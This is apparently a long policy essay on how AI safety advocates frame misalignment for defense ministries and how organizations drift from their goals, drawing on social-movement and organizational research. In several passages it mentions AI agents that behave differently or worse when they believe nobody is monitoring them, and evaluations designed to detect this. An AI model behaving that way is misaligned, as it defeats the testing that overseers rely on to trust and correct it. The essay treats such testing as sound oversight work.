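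Rivalry with China may matter less to voters than advocates assume. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters, who generally preferred rules on AI even when warned that the United States might lose its lead. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

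### From voters to officials

Defense and intelligence officials rarely appear in this research, and no published experiment seems to have tested how they respond to different frames for AI risk. Even surveys of policymakers are scarce. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) lists only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on the subject, a survey by Horowitz and Khan of 690 local officials, whose jobs do not include defense procurement or foreign intelligence.

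Some of the findings should also apply to officials. Social psychologists established long ago that credible speakers are more persuasive, and there is no reason to think officials respond differently. Findings that depend on party loyalty should apply less to career staff, who serve governments of both parties.

A soldier's effect on a security audience is also doubtful. Motta and colleagues chose soldiers partly because the public trusts them and partly because a climate warning from a soldier seems surprising. People in a defense ministry hear warnings from soldiers every day. An AI developer who argues against a sale might surprise them more, although warnings from the heads of AI companies did not move the conservatives in the first focus groups.

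Officials also have longer to think than the participants in Motta's experiment, who spent an average of 73 seconds on the page with the article. An official can ask for a second meeting, call a colleague who knows the speaker and have staff check the claims. The extra time should make evidence and reputation matter more and clever phrasing matter less. It also lets the official's colleagues restate the concern in the office's usual terms.

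On some questions, public opinion may not even show which way officials lean. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in a seven-country experiment that respondents preferred international to national regulation of AI, and that this preference was stronger for military uses than for policing or the workplace. Defense ministries would have to give up some discretion under international rules.

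### What a resonant frame can cost

Advocates who follow all this advice may get a hearing for a version of their concern that leaves out the main point. Ferree (2003) makes the general argument in *Resonance and Radicalism*. She objects that scholars tend to call any idea that gains ground resonant, which makes resonance a circular explanation of success. She proposes measuring resonance against ways of thinking outside the movement, those already contained in a country's courts, constitution and laws. A frame is resonant if it agrees with these and radical if it contradicts them, so the same claim can be mainstream in one country and radical in another.

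Ferree compared newspaper coverage of the abortion debates in the United States and Germany from 1970 to 1994. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court based its decision on individual privacy. In the same decade, Germany's constitutional court affirmed the fetus's right to life, but also women's social needs and the state's duty to help. Feminists in both countries could argue from privacy or from protection. In each country, those whose arguments matched the court's reasoning became the mainstream, and the others were marginalized.

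By framing abortion as a private matter, the American movement left the state with no obvious duty to help a woman who cannot afford one. In 1977 the Supreme Court expressed sympathy for poor women but held that the Constitution does not remedy every social and economic ill. Ferree argues that a movement which seeks resonance accepts such exclusions, along with the loss of the speakers and supporters who cared most about what it left out. She does not say that movements should stop seeking resonance. Radical speakers may achieve little in the short run and can even endanger the movement, but some persist because they hope to change the terms of the debate.

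In a security institution, threat assessments, national strategies and the laws that define an agency's mission take the place of the court rulings. If these documents describe threats as the actions of hostile people, the claim that AI could be dangerous even with no enemy involved is radical in Ferree's sense, however cautiously the advocate puts it. People who insist on that claim, and people who want companies to stop building the most capable systems, are the most likely to be excluded from the discussion. Ferree studied public debate in newspapers, though, and a closed briefing may allow more unusual views because nobody has to defend them in print.

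The audience's beliefs may not determine which frame prevails. Benford and Snow cite the sociologist Valocchi, who found that the integrationist "rights" frame prevailed within the civil rights movement because of who controlled funding, which organizations could win favor with political elites, and which ones those elites repressed, not because it resonated most with the culture. On this account, advocates could come to favor tamper-resistance over alignment because defense bodies pay for work on it, even if no official found the argument for it more convincing.

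### Would a new name fool anyone?

Anton Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (February 2025) argued that advocates could not rescue their agenda by calling it AI security. They had succeeded in 2023, he wrote, because politicians knew little about AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025 politicians knew more, or believed they did, and many in Washington associated AI safety with the Biden administration. Leicht imagined a "head of AI safety" who returns to Congress as "head of AI security" with the same warnings about loss of control and the same wish to limit open-source models. If asked what had changed, this advocate could hardly admit to choosing the new term because Republicans like it.

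Leicht thought that a new name could work only if it signaled a real change in the agenda, and he saw little discussion of which recommendations advocates would give up. Adding secure data centers and export controls to the old list had not helped. The anger in the 2010 climate experiment fits his view, since the readers the security article was meant to attract may have resented the attempt. Advocates' consistency and standing also matter to his argument, because anyone can look up which side they took on SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, and judge the new message accordingly.

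Leicht conceded that a new name might catch on after some years, but he thought advocates could not wait that long. A reader who largely agreed with him added that security is a different argument, not just a different label. Safety concerns the harm we might do to others, the reader wrote, while security concerns the question "What harm might be done to us?" The reader would count AI itself as a potential adversary. This still treats AI as the cause of the danger, as advocates do, and places it in a category that security officials already use. However, it may also encourage officials to use tools, such as deterrence, that suit human enemies.

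Leicht's argument is strongest for elected politicians in a partisan fight. A procurement officer who writes test requirements has less reason to care what the advocate's organization used to call itself, and may only want to know whether the test works. The situation has also changed since Leicht warned that advocates could not count on an accident to help their case. Several had happened by the summer of 2026, and in the focus groups, one of them was persuasive when warnings from famous executives had not been.

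The concern may not need a new frame at all. In the first round of the same groups, participants supported all six policies that Engagious described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as a general idea but were more receptive to specific measures. An advocate might therefore get officials to adopt a good test without persuading them of the reason for it. The risk is that a successor who never accepted the reason will later decide the test isn't worth keeping.

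### Adversaries first

Claims about theft, misuse and sabotage have an advantage over claims about misalignment on almost every part of resonance. A counterintelligence officer has seen comparable cases, trusts the colleagues who report them, regards them as the core of the job and knows many similar stories. The evidence for misalignment has been much better since 2026, and advocates can find a respected speaker to present the concern and tie it to the mission. They still rely on analogies, such as the freshly painted barracks, in place of direct experience and familiar stories.

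Security institutions are therefore likely to accept claims that involve an adversary first and discount the rest. They are more likely to give misalignment a sentence near the end of a speech, a small team, or a requirement with a later deadline than to deny that it exists. When an incident is ambiguous, staff will probably look for an intruder or a faulty setup before they ask what the model was trying to do.

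The order alone would not prove much, because adversaries cause a lot of harm and an agency that followed the evidence would also start with them. The two explanations lead to different predictions when evidence of misalignment grows, as it did in 2026. If officials follow the evidence, staff and money for the problem should increase soon afterward. If resonance matters more, the increase should lag well behind the incidents, except where someone the institution trusts has connected misalignment to its mission.

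## What does the new vocabulary do to the advocates and their organizations?

Advocates who call misalignment a reliability problem every working day for years, among colleagues who do the same, may find it harder to return to plain speech than those who do so for one meeting. Carol Cohn, an American researcher who opposed US nuclear policy, spent a year among the civilian experts who supplied the theory behind it. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) describes how she learned their language and how it changed her thinking.

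### A year among nuclear strategists

In the summer of 1984, Cohn was one of 48 college teachers, ten of them women, at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control. She then stayed for a year at a university center on defense technology, where she attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students. She divides the experience into four stages.

At first Cohn mostly listened to the analysts. A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant burning a city, and "collateral damage" meant human deaths. The analysts laughed at President Reagan for naming the MX missile "the Peacekeeper", but they called it a "damage limitation weapon". Their talk was full of sexual and religious imagery, and they referred to their own community as "the nuclear priesthood". Cohn liked many of them and found them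 funny, intelligent and decent, so she could not explain their work by supposing they were cruel.

In the second stage she learned to speak as they did, and she enjoyed it. Submarine-launched cruise missiles were "slick'ems", and hawks and doves alike took pleasure in the slang. Fluency also made her feel in control. The more conversations she had in the language, the less nuclear war frightened her. She thought this was partly because her effort went into decoding acronyms, and partly because the language put her in the position of someone who uses the weapons. She compares a general's remarks on keeping communications working in a "nuclear environment" with a novelist's description of burned, screaming survivors, which nobody could express in the general's vocabulary.

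In the third stage, dialogue, Cohn asked her questions in ordinary English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded, however well informed the questions were. She soon gave up and used terms like "escalation dominance" and "preemptive strikes", which got her long and serious answers. But she could no longer say what she had come to say. The closest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which referred to the numbers and types of weapons on each side, and anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist. She found that she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would kill.

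A calculation about missiles helped Cohn see why. Analysts assumed that an attacker needed two warheads to destroy one missile in its silo. If every missile carries a single warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one, and a commentator she quotes concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". If each missile carries ten warheads, it can destroy five missiles in their silos, which gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. The calculation is correct, but it counts only missiles. In the first case, the country left with more missiles may have just suffered a thousand nuclear explosions. Cohn concluded that blunter words would not fix this, because analysts who said "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" would still be counting missiles.

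By the fourth stage, which she calls terror, she had begun to think in the language. She would get excited about a new military argument for promising never to use nuclear weapons first, then realize a day or two later that she had been acting as though the moral arguments were not enough. After some effort comparing two arms control proposals, she would discover that both assumed permanent conflict with the Soviet Union, then remember that she had known this before she arrived.

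Cohn concluded that learning the experts' vocabulary is "a transformative, rather than an additive, process", though reformers usually expect to add it to what they already believe. People who learn it argue about good and bad nuclear weapons instead of whether to have them, but critics who refuse to learn it can expect to be ignored. She had no solution to this dilemma. She also doubted that fluency brought much influence, because she suspected that the strategists' reasoning mostly justified decisions made on other grounds. Still, she thought learning the language had been worthwhile because it let her ask questions she could not have asked from outside, such as which people and institutions were actually responsible for building more weapons.

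A similar change could happen in AI safety. A researcher might join a defense project to ask whether an AI agent should run supply lines at all, and a year later be arguing about how often a person should review its decisions. The second question is worth asking, but the project has a problem if nobody is still asking the first. Just as the missile calculations left out deaths, an assurance review can leave out misalignment if no written requirement covers it.

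Cohn's evidence is her account of her own experience, and there is no comparison case. The vocabulary came with luxurious accommodations, a large honorarium and lunches with prominent politicians, and she acknowledges that the words were only part of the appeal. She also recovered enough to write the article. People permanently changed by the language would be less likely to write one, so accounts like hers may understate how often such lasting change happens.

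### Forewarned

Colleen Larkin, who studies nuclear strategy, read Cohn's article in 2016 as an undergraduate in an all-women class. She took it partly as a dare to master the language and outdo the men who used it. In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Larkin (2025) reports that the jargon no longer disturbs her and that she has sometimes felt frustrated with newcomers who recoil from it and then say little. She writes that recoiling is probably the most normal response, and she blames her own disdain on indoctrination.

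Larkin's experience suggests that knowing about the effect in advance does not prevent it, though it may help a person notice it. She is not a clear example of lost conviction, because she does not say she entered the field to campaign against nuclear weapons. She has also become more sympathetic to policymakers, most of whom she believes want to reduce nuclear dangers. Some of that sympathy may reflect better knowledge. The vocabulary has not removed moral concern from the field either. The closest thing to a fistfight she has seen among nuclear policy professionals began over the civilians who might die in a "limited" nuclear exchange.

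Larkin has no answer to Cohn's dilemma either, beyond proceeding with caution. She suggests that scholars may have more freedom than policymakers to ask what the terms mean. An AI safety advocate at a university might keep asking awkward questions for longer than one at a ministry, but Larkin had to master the language for her academic career too.

### Insiders with a cause

Other research examines people who tried to change their employers. *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, by Meyerson and Scully (1995), introduced the term "tempered radicals" for people committed both to their organization and to a cause at odds with its dominant culture. The CGO Insights brief *Tempered Radicalism* says people commonly escape the discomfort of this ambivalence by leaving or assimilating. One woman in the brief wanted her employer to provide on-site child care. If she raised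 it early, she might be labeled a strident activist and miss a promotion, but if she waited for the promotion, she might put off her concerns for too long. Someone in a defense ministry who worries about misalignment faces much the same choice. Waiting is also risky because, the brief warns, people who learn to be insiders may become less likely to use the position they have won.

Some advocates keep their goals when they change their vocabulary. *The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) describes how Barbara Waugh, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, organized a conference on environmental sustainability in the late 1990s. The term was so unfamiliar to senior management that one executive assumed the conference was about sustaining profits. Eight months into the planning, the company canceled all conferences to save money. Some of Waugh's speakers came from important customers, so she renamed the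 event a "customer visit" and removed the posters that called it a conference. In September 1998, 150 people attended, and the program still included a talk on how global corporations destroy indigenous cultures. By 2004, about 500 employees belonged to a sustainability network, and the company gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices.

Waugh changed the label and kept the content, which is what AI safety advocates hope to do when they say "assurance". She also had company, because the event brought together employees who had been isolated in their divisions and who could talk plainly to one another afterward. A tempered radical told Meyerson, "You can't keep sane on your own." Cohn had one ally at her workshop, another woman with whom she occasionally exchanged disbelieving glances.

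Meyerson recommends framing an agenda in language that the powerful accept, and she thinks small, concrete victories may be the best protection against co-optation because they remind people what they care about. However, her sample favors people who kept their commitments. After 30 early interviews, she spoke to 182 people in three companies and to 56 other professionals, including a Navy admiral, who described themselves as agents of change. People who had assimilated completely would be unlikely to describe themselves that way.

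The means of protest open to insiders also matter. *Faithful and Fearless* (Katzenstein, 1999) draws on interviews with more than a hundred women in the US military and the American Catholic Church. It describes these feminists' protest as "less lawbreaking than norm-breaking" (quoted in Woliver's 2002 review). Women in the military took their grievances to the courts and Congress, while feminists in the church wrote, held workshops and conferences, and rethought, often radically, what faith and justice mean. Katzenstein attributes the difference to the law, which regulates the military but not the church.

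A court hears only the claims that the law recognizes, so a legal route probably gives insiders more power to press a narrower range of demands. The women in the church could ask larger questions but could not force anyone to answer them. AI safety staff in a security institution may have neither advantage, because they have no obvious case to bring if an official ignores misalignment, and secrecy limits what they can say at a workshop.

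Corporate environmental staff are perhaps the closest comparison, because they too present a concern about long-term harm as something their employer already wants. For *Hippies on the Third Floor* (2012), Wright, Nyberg and Grant interviewed sustainability managers and consultants in Australia. These people moved between several identities, including the rational manager, the green change agent and the committed activist, and told stories about their lives that made the identities fit together. A person can apparently make the business case at work and still be an activist elsewhere. The same stories could also make a compromise easier to live with, but interviews alone cannot show whether they did.

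These studies do not show that a borrowed vocabulary always converts the people who use it. Cohn's change went furthest when she was nearly alone and had to use the experts' terms to be taken seriously. Waugh had colleagues who shared her purpose and an event where they could speak freely. A lone AI safety researcher on loan to an intelligence agency is in a position more like Cohn's.

### How organizations lose their goals

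An organization's goal can change even if none of its members changes their beliefs. The sociologist Robert Michels had served in Germany's Social Democratic Party and become disillusioned with its leaders. In 1911 he argued that every organization, however democratic, ends up controlled by a few people. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Tolbert and Hiatt explain his reasoning in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*.

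As an organization grows, its members can no longer meet to decide everything, so they delegate. The delegates learn rules and routines that other members do not know, and they control what members and outsiders hear. The longer they serve, the harder they are to replace. They also come to depend on their salaries. Once losing office would ruin them, they avoid anything that might provoke the state or turn public opinion against the organization, even when its original goal calls for it. If a member leads a revolt, the delegates invite that person to join them, which Philip Selznick later studied as co-optation.

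Security work would probably strengthen several of these steps. If only some of an AI safety group's staff hold security clearances, its donors, its board and many of its researchers cannot read the reports it is paid to write. Leaders with clearances can say that the client would never accept a certain recommendation, and no one without a clearance can check whether that is true.

Michels generalized from his own experience of parties and universities, and he was so pessimistic about democratic organization that he ended up supporting Mussolini. Tolbert and Hiatt extend his argument to corporations, where managers and shareholders may have different interests. Several studies found that firms with more concentrated ownership were more profitable or productive, but others found no relationship, so leaders' separate interests do not always harm the people they are supposed to serve.

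Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) describes a kind of goal displacement that requires no self-interest. An organization trains its staff to follow rules so that they will act predictably. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake and apply them even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American officials held that Balchen did not qualify for citizenship because the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though it was an American expedition and he traveled on a ship that flew the American flag. An evaluator makes the same mistake if they see an AI agent do something strange, find no box for it on the form and record a pass.

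In *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* (1968), Warner and Havens argued that displacement is more likely when a goal is so intangible that nobody can easily tell how close the organization is to reaching it. Staff and funders still want to know whether the work is going well, so they turn to things they can count and begin to manage for those. Preventing misalignment is a very intangible goal because success means that something does not happen, which is much harder to report than the number of models tested.

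Each cause calls for a different response. A large endowment might free leaders from depending on a client, but it would do little about staff who trust the form more than what they observe themselves. It might not help at all where goals are intangible, since the trustees would probably want numbers too.

### A safety group paid by the evaluation

In a hypothetical case, a nonprofit with ten researchers exists to find out whether AI models pursue aims that nobody intended. Each researcher works 48 weeks a year and costs $10,000 a week, including computing and overhead, so the group has 480 researcher-weeks and needs $4.8 million a year. All of its income comes from a defense ministry, which pays a fixed fee for each evaluation the group delivers.

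The ministry pays the same for two different products that are both called "evaluation". A routine evaluation takes four researcher-weeks and measures a model's error rate and resistance to tampering. An investigation takes 24 weeks and looks for signs that the model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

At a fee of $60,000, a routine evaluation brings in $15,000 per week of work and an investigation brings in $2,500. The researchers care about misalignment, so they do as many investigations as they can afford and use routine work to cover the loss. The ministry then negotiates the fee down twice.

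| Fee per evaluation | Routine evaluations | Investigations | Total delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| $48,000 | 96 | 4 | 100 |
| $40,000 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The group breaks even in every row. Cutting the fee by a fifth halves the number of investigations, and cutting it by a third ends them, even though nobody in the group has changed their mind about misalignment. Meanwhile the total delivered rises by half, so the director can truthfully report a record year.

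So far, the trouble comes from a tight budget and a client that counts what is easy to count, as Warner and Havens would expect. Merton's mechanism could become the cause later. Suppose the fee returns to $60,000 after five years. The group can afford eight investigations again, but the people who knew how to run them have left, and newer staff have learned that a proper evaluation takes four weeks and follows the protocol. They may see a 24-week inquiry with no fixed procedure as sloppy work.

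Michels' mechanism would appear if a researcher noticed that an agent the ministry had already bought behaved worse when unmonitored, and the director asked for more evidence before anyone wrote it up. The director would have ten salaries to protect and a competitor waiting for the contract. The request would be hard to oppose because more evidence would be useful, but no one would have the paid time to collect it.

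Donors could cover the loss, but at the lowest fee an investigation costs $240,000 and earns $40,000, so they would have to provide $200,000 for each one. Most of the financial pressure would disappear if the ministry's contract paid for researchers' time or set a separate price for investigations. The vocabulary hides the problem because the same word is used for both products, which makes them look interchangeable to an official comparing this year's total with last year's.

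### Organizations that resisted or recovered

Zald and Ash (1966) argued in *Social Movement Organizations* that how a movement organization changes depends on public sentiment, relations with other organizations in the movement, success or failure, leadership, and the tendency of groups to split. They denied that such organizations must grow more conservative or put their own survival first, and treated that prediction, which they traced to Michels and Max Weber, as part of this broader account.

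On this account, an AI safety group with a security contract need not become steadily more cautious. If an incident raises public alarm, supporters may expect bolder demands. A rival group that takes no government money may attract the researchers who care most about misalignment, and the first group might have to speak more plainly to keep them. Dissatisfied staff can also leave and start a new group. The original concern then survives in the movement, although the people who still press it may have lost their access to the ministry.

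Lipset, Trow and Coleman's study of American printers in the 1950s found a well-known exception to Michels' law. The International Typographical Union had kept two competing factions and changed its top officials fairly often. Officials earned little more than members, so they had less to lose by leaving office. Members could force a vote on an issue, and because printers worked odd hours, they socialized with one another and argued about union politics. Tolbert and Hiatt point out that nobody can separate the effects of these conditions. The conditions may also be hard to reproduce in an advocacy group that has donors and staff but few voting members.

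Organizations that have drifted sometimes recover. In *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000), Voss and Sherman studied local unions in Northern California, some of which had returned to using disruptive tactics to organize new workers after years of mostly serving existing members. The locals that changed most had gone through a political crisis that brought in new leaders. They also had staff who had been activists outside the labor movement, and their national union pushed for change. An AI incident could produce a similar crisis in a safety group. The crisis would be more likely to lead to renewal if the group could recruit people who had never learned to describe the problem in the client's terms.

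Advocacy groups may also need to make some compromises to survive. Scholars have long debated whether professional staff make a social movement more moderate, and Tolbert and Hiatt cite Staggenborg's finding that professionalization can also keep a movement from dissolving. A group that supports itself with routine evaluations through several quiet years will at least still exist when an incident makes its founding concern urgent. But it can act on that concern only if someone there still knows how to investigate it.

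### Drift or a change of mind?

An organization can also change its goal for good reasons. David Sills' *The Volunteers* (1957) examined the American foundation behind the March of Dimes, which had mobilized volunteers since the 1930s to raise money for polio research. When a vaccine arrived in the 1950s, the foundation had a full-time staff, long-term contracts for facilities and extensive experience managing volunteers. It took up birth defects instead of closing. Tolbert and Hiatt suspect that leaders' interest in keeping their organizations going explains much of what happens in such cases, though the studies rarely make this explicit. But a working network of volunteers is also valuable, and dissolving it while children had other diseases would have been wasteful.

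Both motives may well have been present, so motive is a poor way to tell drift from a justified change. A better test is what happened to the old goal. In a justified change, the goal has been met, as when the foundation could point to a vaccine, or somebody has produced evidence that the original claim was wrong or less important than people had thought. With drift, the goal remains unmet and nobody has refuted the claim, but people stop bringing it up. Cohn noticed this in herself. Nobody had argued her out of her doubts about the assumptions behind arms control, but she had stopped thinking about them.

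Suppose a researcher joins a ministry because she is worried about misalignment, and two years later says that stolen model weights are the greater danger. She may have seen good evidence of attempted thefts, and security staff may have taught her a great deal about foreign intelligence services. If her reasons would persuade someone who does not depend on the ministry, she has probably changed her mind because she learned something. It would be a different problem if no evidence from the ministry could change an advocate's mind.

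Secrecy complicates this check because she may be unable to share her reasons. Colleagues can still ask her to make the original case for worrying about misalignment as its supporters would, and then explain where it fails or why it can wait. If she can do neither, she has more likely forgotten the case than rejected it. They can also look at whether her other revisions tend to suit her employer. Someone who follows the evidence should sometimes reach conclusions that the employer dislikes, so a long run of convenient ones is a warning sign. Anthropic made an inconvenient revision of this kind in its second account of its 2026 incidents, which added misalignment to the diagnosis.

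### What to look for in the record

If these pressures affect AI safety groups as they have affected other organizations, the groups will probably do more of the work that a security host values, such as testing models' resistance to tampering, running exercises against simulated attackers and advising on how to guard model weights. They will probably also make fewer claims that the host cannot use, such as that a model can pass every available test and still have aims nobody intended, or that the ministry should not give a particular task to an agent at all. The groups will probably not retract these claims, but will include them in fewer reports, then only in the background section, and eventually not at all.

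To test this, a researcher could compare what a group published before and after its first security contract with what similar groups published without one. If both kinds of group went quiet at the same time, the contract would be a poor explanation, and the cause might be a political change, such as the one that made "AI safety" an awkward label in Washington. The prediction would also fail if groups that depend on security money kept publishing findings that embarrassed their clients, or if they dropped claims about misalignment only after giving evidence against those claims.

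A group may be making its most uncomfortable claims in classified reports, so its public silence about misalignment does not prove that it has drifted from its original concern. Outsiders could still look at its job advertisements, its training for new staff and the share of researchers' time spent on misalignment. If the group keeps hiring people to investigate unintended aims in AI systems, and gives them the months the work takes, it has probably kept its concern even if it rarely uses the word "misalignment".

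## What does an institution do with a concern it takes in?

A defense ministry can take in a safety group's concern about misalignment and turn it into something else, even if the group itself still holds the original concern. Sociologists call it co-optation when an institution takes in challengers or their ideas, usually without granting the change they sought. The people taken in can also change the institution, as they did in the best-known early study, which described a government agency that absorbed people who might have opposed it.

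### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity, make fertilizer and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. Power companies fought it in court, and many local leaders distrusted a new federal agency. The TVA's directors adopted a "grass roots" doctrine of working through the valley's existing institutions. The sociologist Philip Selznick did fieldwork at the agency during the Second World War and traced the doctrine's consequences in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949).

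In farming, the local institutions were the land-grant colleges, public universities with a network of county agents who advised farmers. The agents had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. The TVA let the colleges run its fertilizer program in the counties and filled its agricultural department with people who shared the colleges' outlook. In exchange, it gained local support and allies in Congress, who helped protect its electricity program.

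Relying on this support led the TVA to change its policies. At first it bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public conservation and recreation. The agricultural staff disliked public ownership, and the agency began buying as little land as it could. It sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies and kept the federal Soil Conservation Service from working freely in the valley. Its farm program also bypassed the Black land-grant colleges and did little for tenant farmers. Selznick did not think the TVA's leaders had planned any of this when they chose to work with local institutions.

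He distinguished two ways of absorbing outsiders. In formal co-optation, an organization gives them a visible role, such as seats on a committee, and shares responsibility with them but little power. In informal co-optation, it gives a powerful group a real say over policy without publicly acknowledging it. The local farmers' associations that helped distribute fertilizer had a mostly formal role, while the colleges had informal power over the agricultural department.

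Later scholars have emphasized different parts of Selznick's account. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) presents co-optation as a pernicious method in which leaders invite others to share power while trying to preserve their own and appear legitimate. *Missing in Action* (2015) emphasizes his worry that interest groups deflect organizations from their goals. Both readings fit the TVA, which protected its electricity program by giving way on farming. Richard Colignon's reanalysis, *Power Plays*, attributes more of the agency's development to political conflict and "ruthless domination" during the New Deal. One of the TVA's three original directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee, so the colleges had support among its leaders from the start. Absorption may therefore explain less of the change in policy than Selznick thought.

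Even so, the case suggests that advocates should ask what a host institution needs that outsiders can withhold. The colleges had an office in almost every county and friends in Congress. AI safety researchers have scarce expertise, and a government institute that cannot test a model without them may have to accept some of their ideas about what to test for. AISI, which employs many such researchers, is the obvious candidate. A defense ministry that wants to buy AI agents needs the companies that build them much more than it needs safety researchers. It might give a researcher the more visible role, a seat on an advisory board that meets twice a year, but give its suppliers more influence by letting them help draft the rules for testing.

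### Being heard and getting results

The sociologist William Gamson separated these two kinds of success in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He sampled 53 American groups that had challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945, including labor unions, reform societies and radical parties. He asked whether each group's opponents had come to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented, for instance by consulting or negotiating with it, and whether those people had gained new advantages. Together, the two answers give four possible outcomes.

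| | Gained new advantages | Gained none |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accepted the group | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| Opponents did not accept it | Preemption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Co-optation in this strict sense was the rarest outcome. Of the 25 groups whose opponents accepted them, 20 also won something, compared with 6 of the 28 groups that never gained acceptance. An advocate who gets a meeting at the ministry therefore has no reason to assume that it will lead to co-optation.

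However, the figures do not show that acceptance produces results. A union strong enough to make an employer negotiate was probably also strong enough to win a raise. A group can also gain new advantages without getting what it wanted most. Gamson found that groups seeking to displace their opponents almost always failed, so his successes come mainly from groups whose demands left their opponents in place. Limits on a ministry's use of AI fall somewhere in between, since they leave the ministry in place but take away some of its freedom.

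Acceptance and results can also occur separately in AI policy. ControlAI has many backers in the British Parliament, which is a form of acceptance, but Britain has not banned superintelligent AI. Preemption deserves more attention than advocates tend to give it. A ministry might refuse to meet any AI safety group and still order its engineers to check whether agents behave differently when unmonitored. The groups would have good reason to feel slighted, but their concern would have survived. The survival test applies to the concern, so invitations to advocates don't count towards it.

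### Ten years in five companies

Gamson's categories describe how a challenge ended, but they are little help in explaining what happens inside an institution that has sincerely taken up a cause. A study of how five large corporations in Australia responded to climate change is more useful here. Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg followed the companies from 2005 to 2015, published the research as *An Inconvenient Truth* (2017), and summarized it in *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018). The companies worked in banking, manufacturing, insurance, media and energy, and all five publicly promoted themselves as leaders on the issue. At all five, the early commitments declined into ordinary business concerns.

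The process had three stages. In the framing stage, senior executives presented climate change as a strategic business issue. They linked it with innovation, opportunity and "win-win outcomes", and avoided words like "regulation" and "sacrifice". The sustainability manager of a huge industrial conglomerate said, "We're eliminating the false choice between great economics and the environment." This framing left out the possibility that the companies might have to give something up. It implied that every good climate policy would also make money, so the companies had no reason to plan for any that would not.

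In the localizing stage, managers turned the general statements into practices that mattered to their own business. They cut energy use, sold "green" products and ran programs to change the corporate culture. To justify this work, they measured energy savings, sales of the new products and employees' satisfaction, and some put an internal price on carbon. These were real achievements, but most of the measures tracked benefits to the company, and a company can sell more green products every year while its total emissions rise. Managers could easily lose sight of whether emissions were falling fast enough for the climate, because the business case did not depend on it.

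In the third stage, normalizing, executives brought the initiatives back into line with shareholder value. Some companies were doing worse and had new chief executives who wanted to go "back to basics". Some saw new business in fossil fuels. Australia's government also dismantled its climate legislation, which removed an outside reason to act. A senior manager at an insurer called the earlier climate work "a nice thing to have in good times". Companies cut programs back or folded them into broader ones on "sustainability" and "resilience". By then climate change had lost its separate place on the agenda, along with its dedicated staff and money.

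Criticism from shareholders, other managers, the media, politicians and other corporations drove the companies from one stage to the next. Some critics doubted that the companies were sincere, while others complained that the programs did not make enough money. Managers tried to satisfy both by making the programs more practical and measuring their benefits, but each round of criticism exposed the conflict between profit and deep cuts in emissions. When managers could no longer maintain the compromise, they put profit first. Wright and Nyberg conclude that governments should regulate the extraction and use of fossil fuels instead of relying on companies to act voluntarily.

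Five companies are too few to support a general rule, and these five may have been unusual. They had made bold public promises, so they had more to retreat from than companies that promised nothing. The repeal of the climate legislation would also have weakened even well-designed programs. Comparing these companies with similar ones in a country that kept its climate laws would help show how much of the decline had internal causes.

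A defense ministry could dilute a concern about misalignment without anyone acting cynically, because people there ask what each program contributes to the mission. It might first take up the issue as part of "trusted AI", a phrase that implies both safety and military advantage. Officials would then stop discussing whether some tasks are unsuitable for AI agents, and program managers would count the models tested and the staff trained. A few years later, a budget cut, a new minister or a rival's successful deployment would lead someone to ask why testing takes so long, and the ministry would merge the work into a general program on software quality.

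The ten-year period also suggests that it takes years to judge what an institution does with a concern. An observer at the five companies in the second or third year would have found enthusiastic executives, new staff and measurable progress. Most security bodies took up AI safety only after 2023, and even the oldest commitments are still recent.

### How the courts took in community mediation

The companies Wright and Nyberg studied gradually stopped doing what they had promised. An institution can also expand a movement's program and change its purpose. Coy and Hedeen describe this happening to community mediation in the United States in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005). The movement began in the late 1970s as an alternative to courts that its supporters considered slow, expensive and unresponsive. They wanted trained volunteers to help neighbors resolve their own disputes,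 and they cared about social justice and local control as well as settlements. Over the next quarter century, community mediation became increasingly tied to the courts.

Coy and Hedeen divide the process into four stages, each with several steps. In the first, inception and engagement, a movement challenges an institution and the two begin to deal with each other. A judge with a crowded docket, for example, has an obvious reason to deal with people who offer to settle disputes elsewhere. In the second, appropriation, the institution takes up the movement's language and techniques, as a court does when it sets up its own "mediation" program.

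During assimilation, the movement's people and programs become part of the institution's work, and their goals begin to follow the institution's. A mediation center that gets most of its cases from a court will find it hard to ignore how many cases the court wants cleared. In the final stage, regulation, official rules define what counts as mediation and who may practice it. The movement then has to decide whether to comply, resist or start again somewhere else.

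At each step the activists could point to a gain. Court referrals bring cases to a center that might otherwise sit empty, and official standards protect the public from incompetent mediators. Coy and Hedeen therefore treat co-optation as a matter of degree and discuss the dilemmas activists faced. Community mediation did help many people settle disputes, and a quick settlement has some value even to someone who had hoped to change the justice system.

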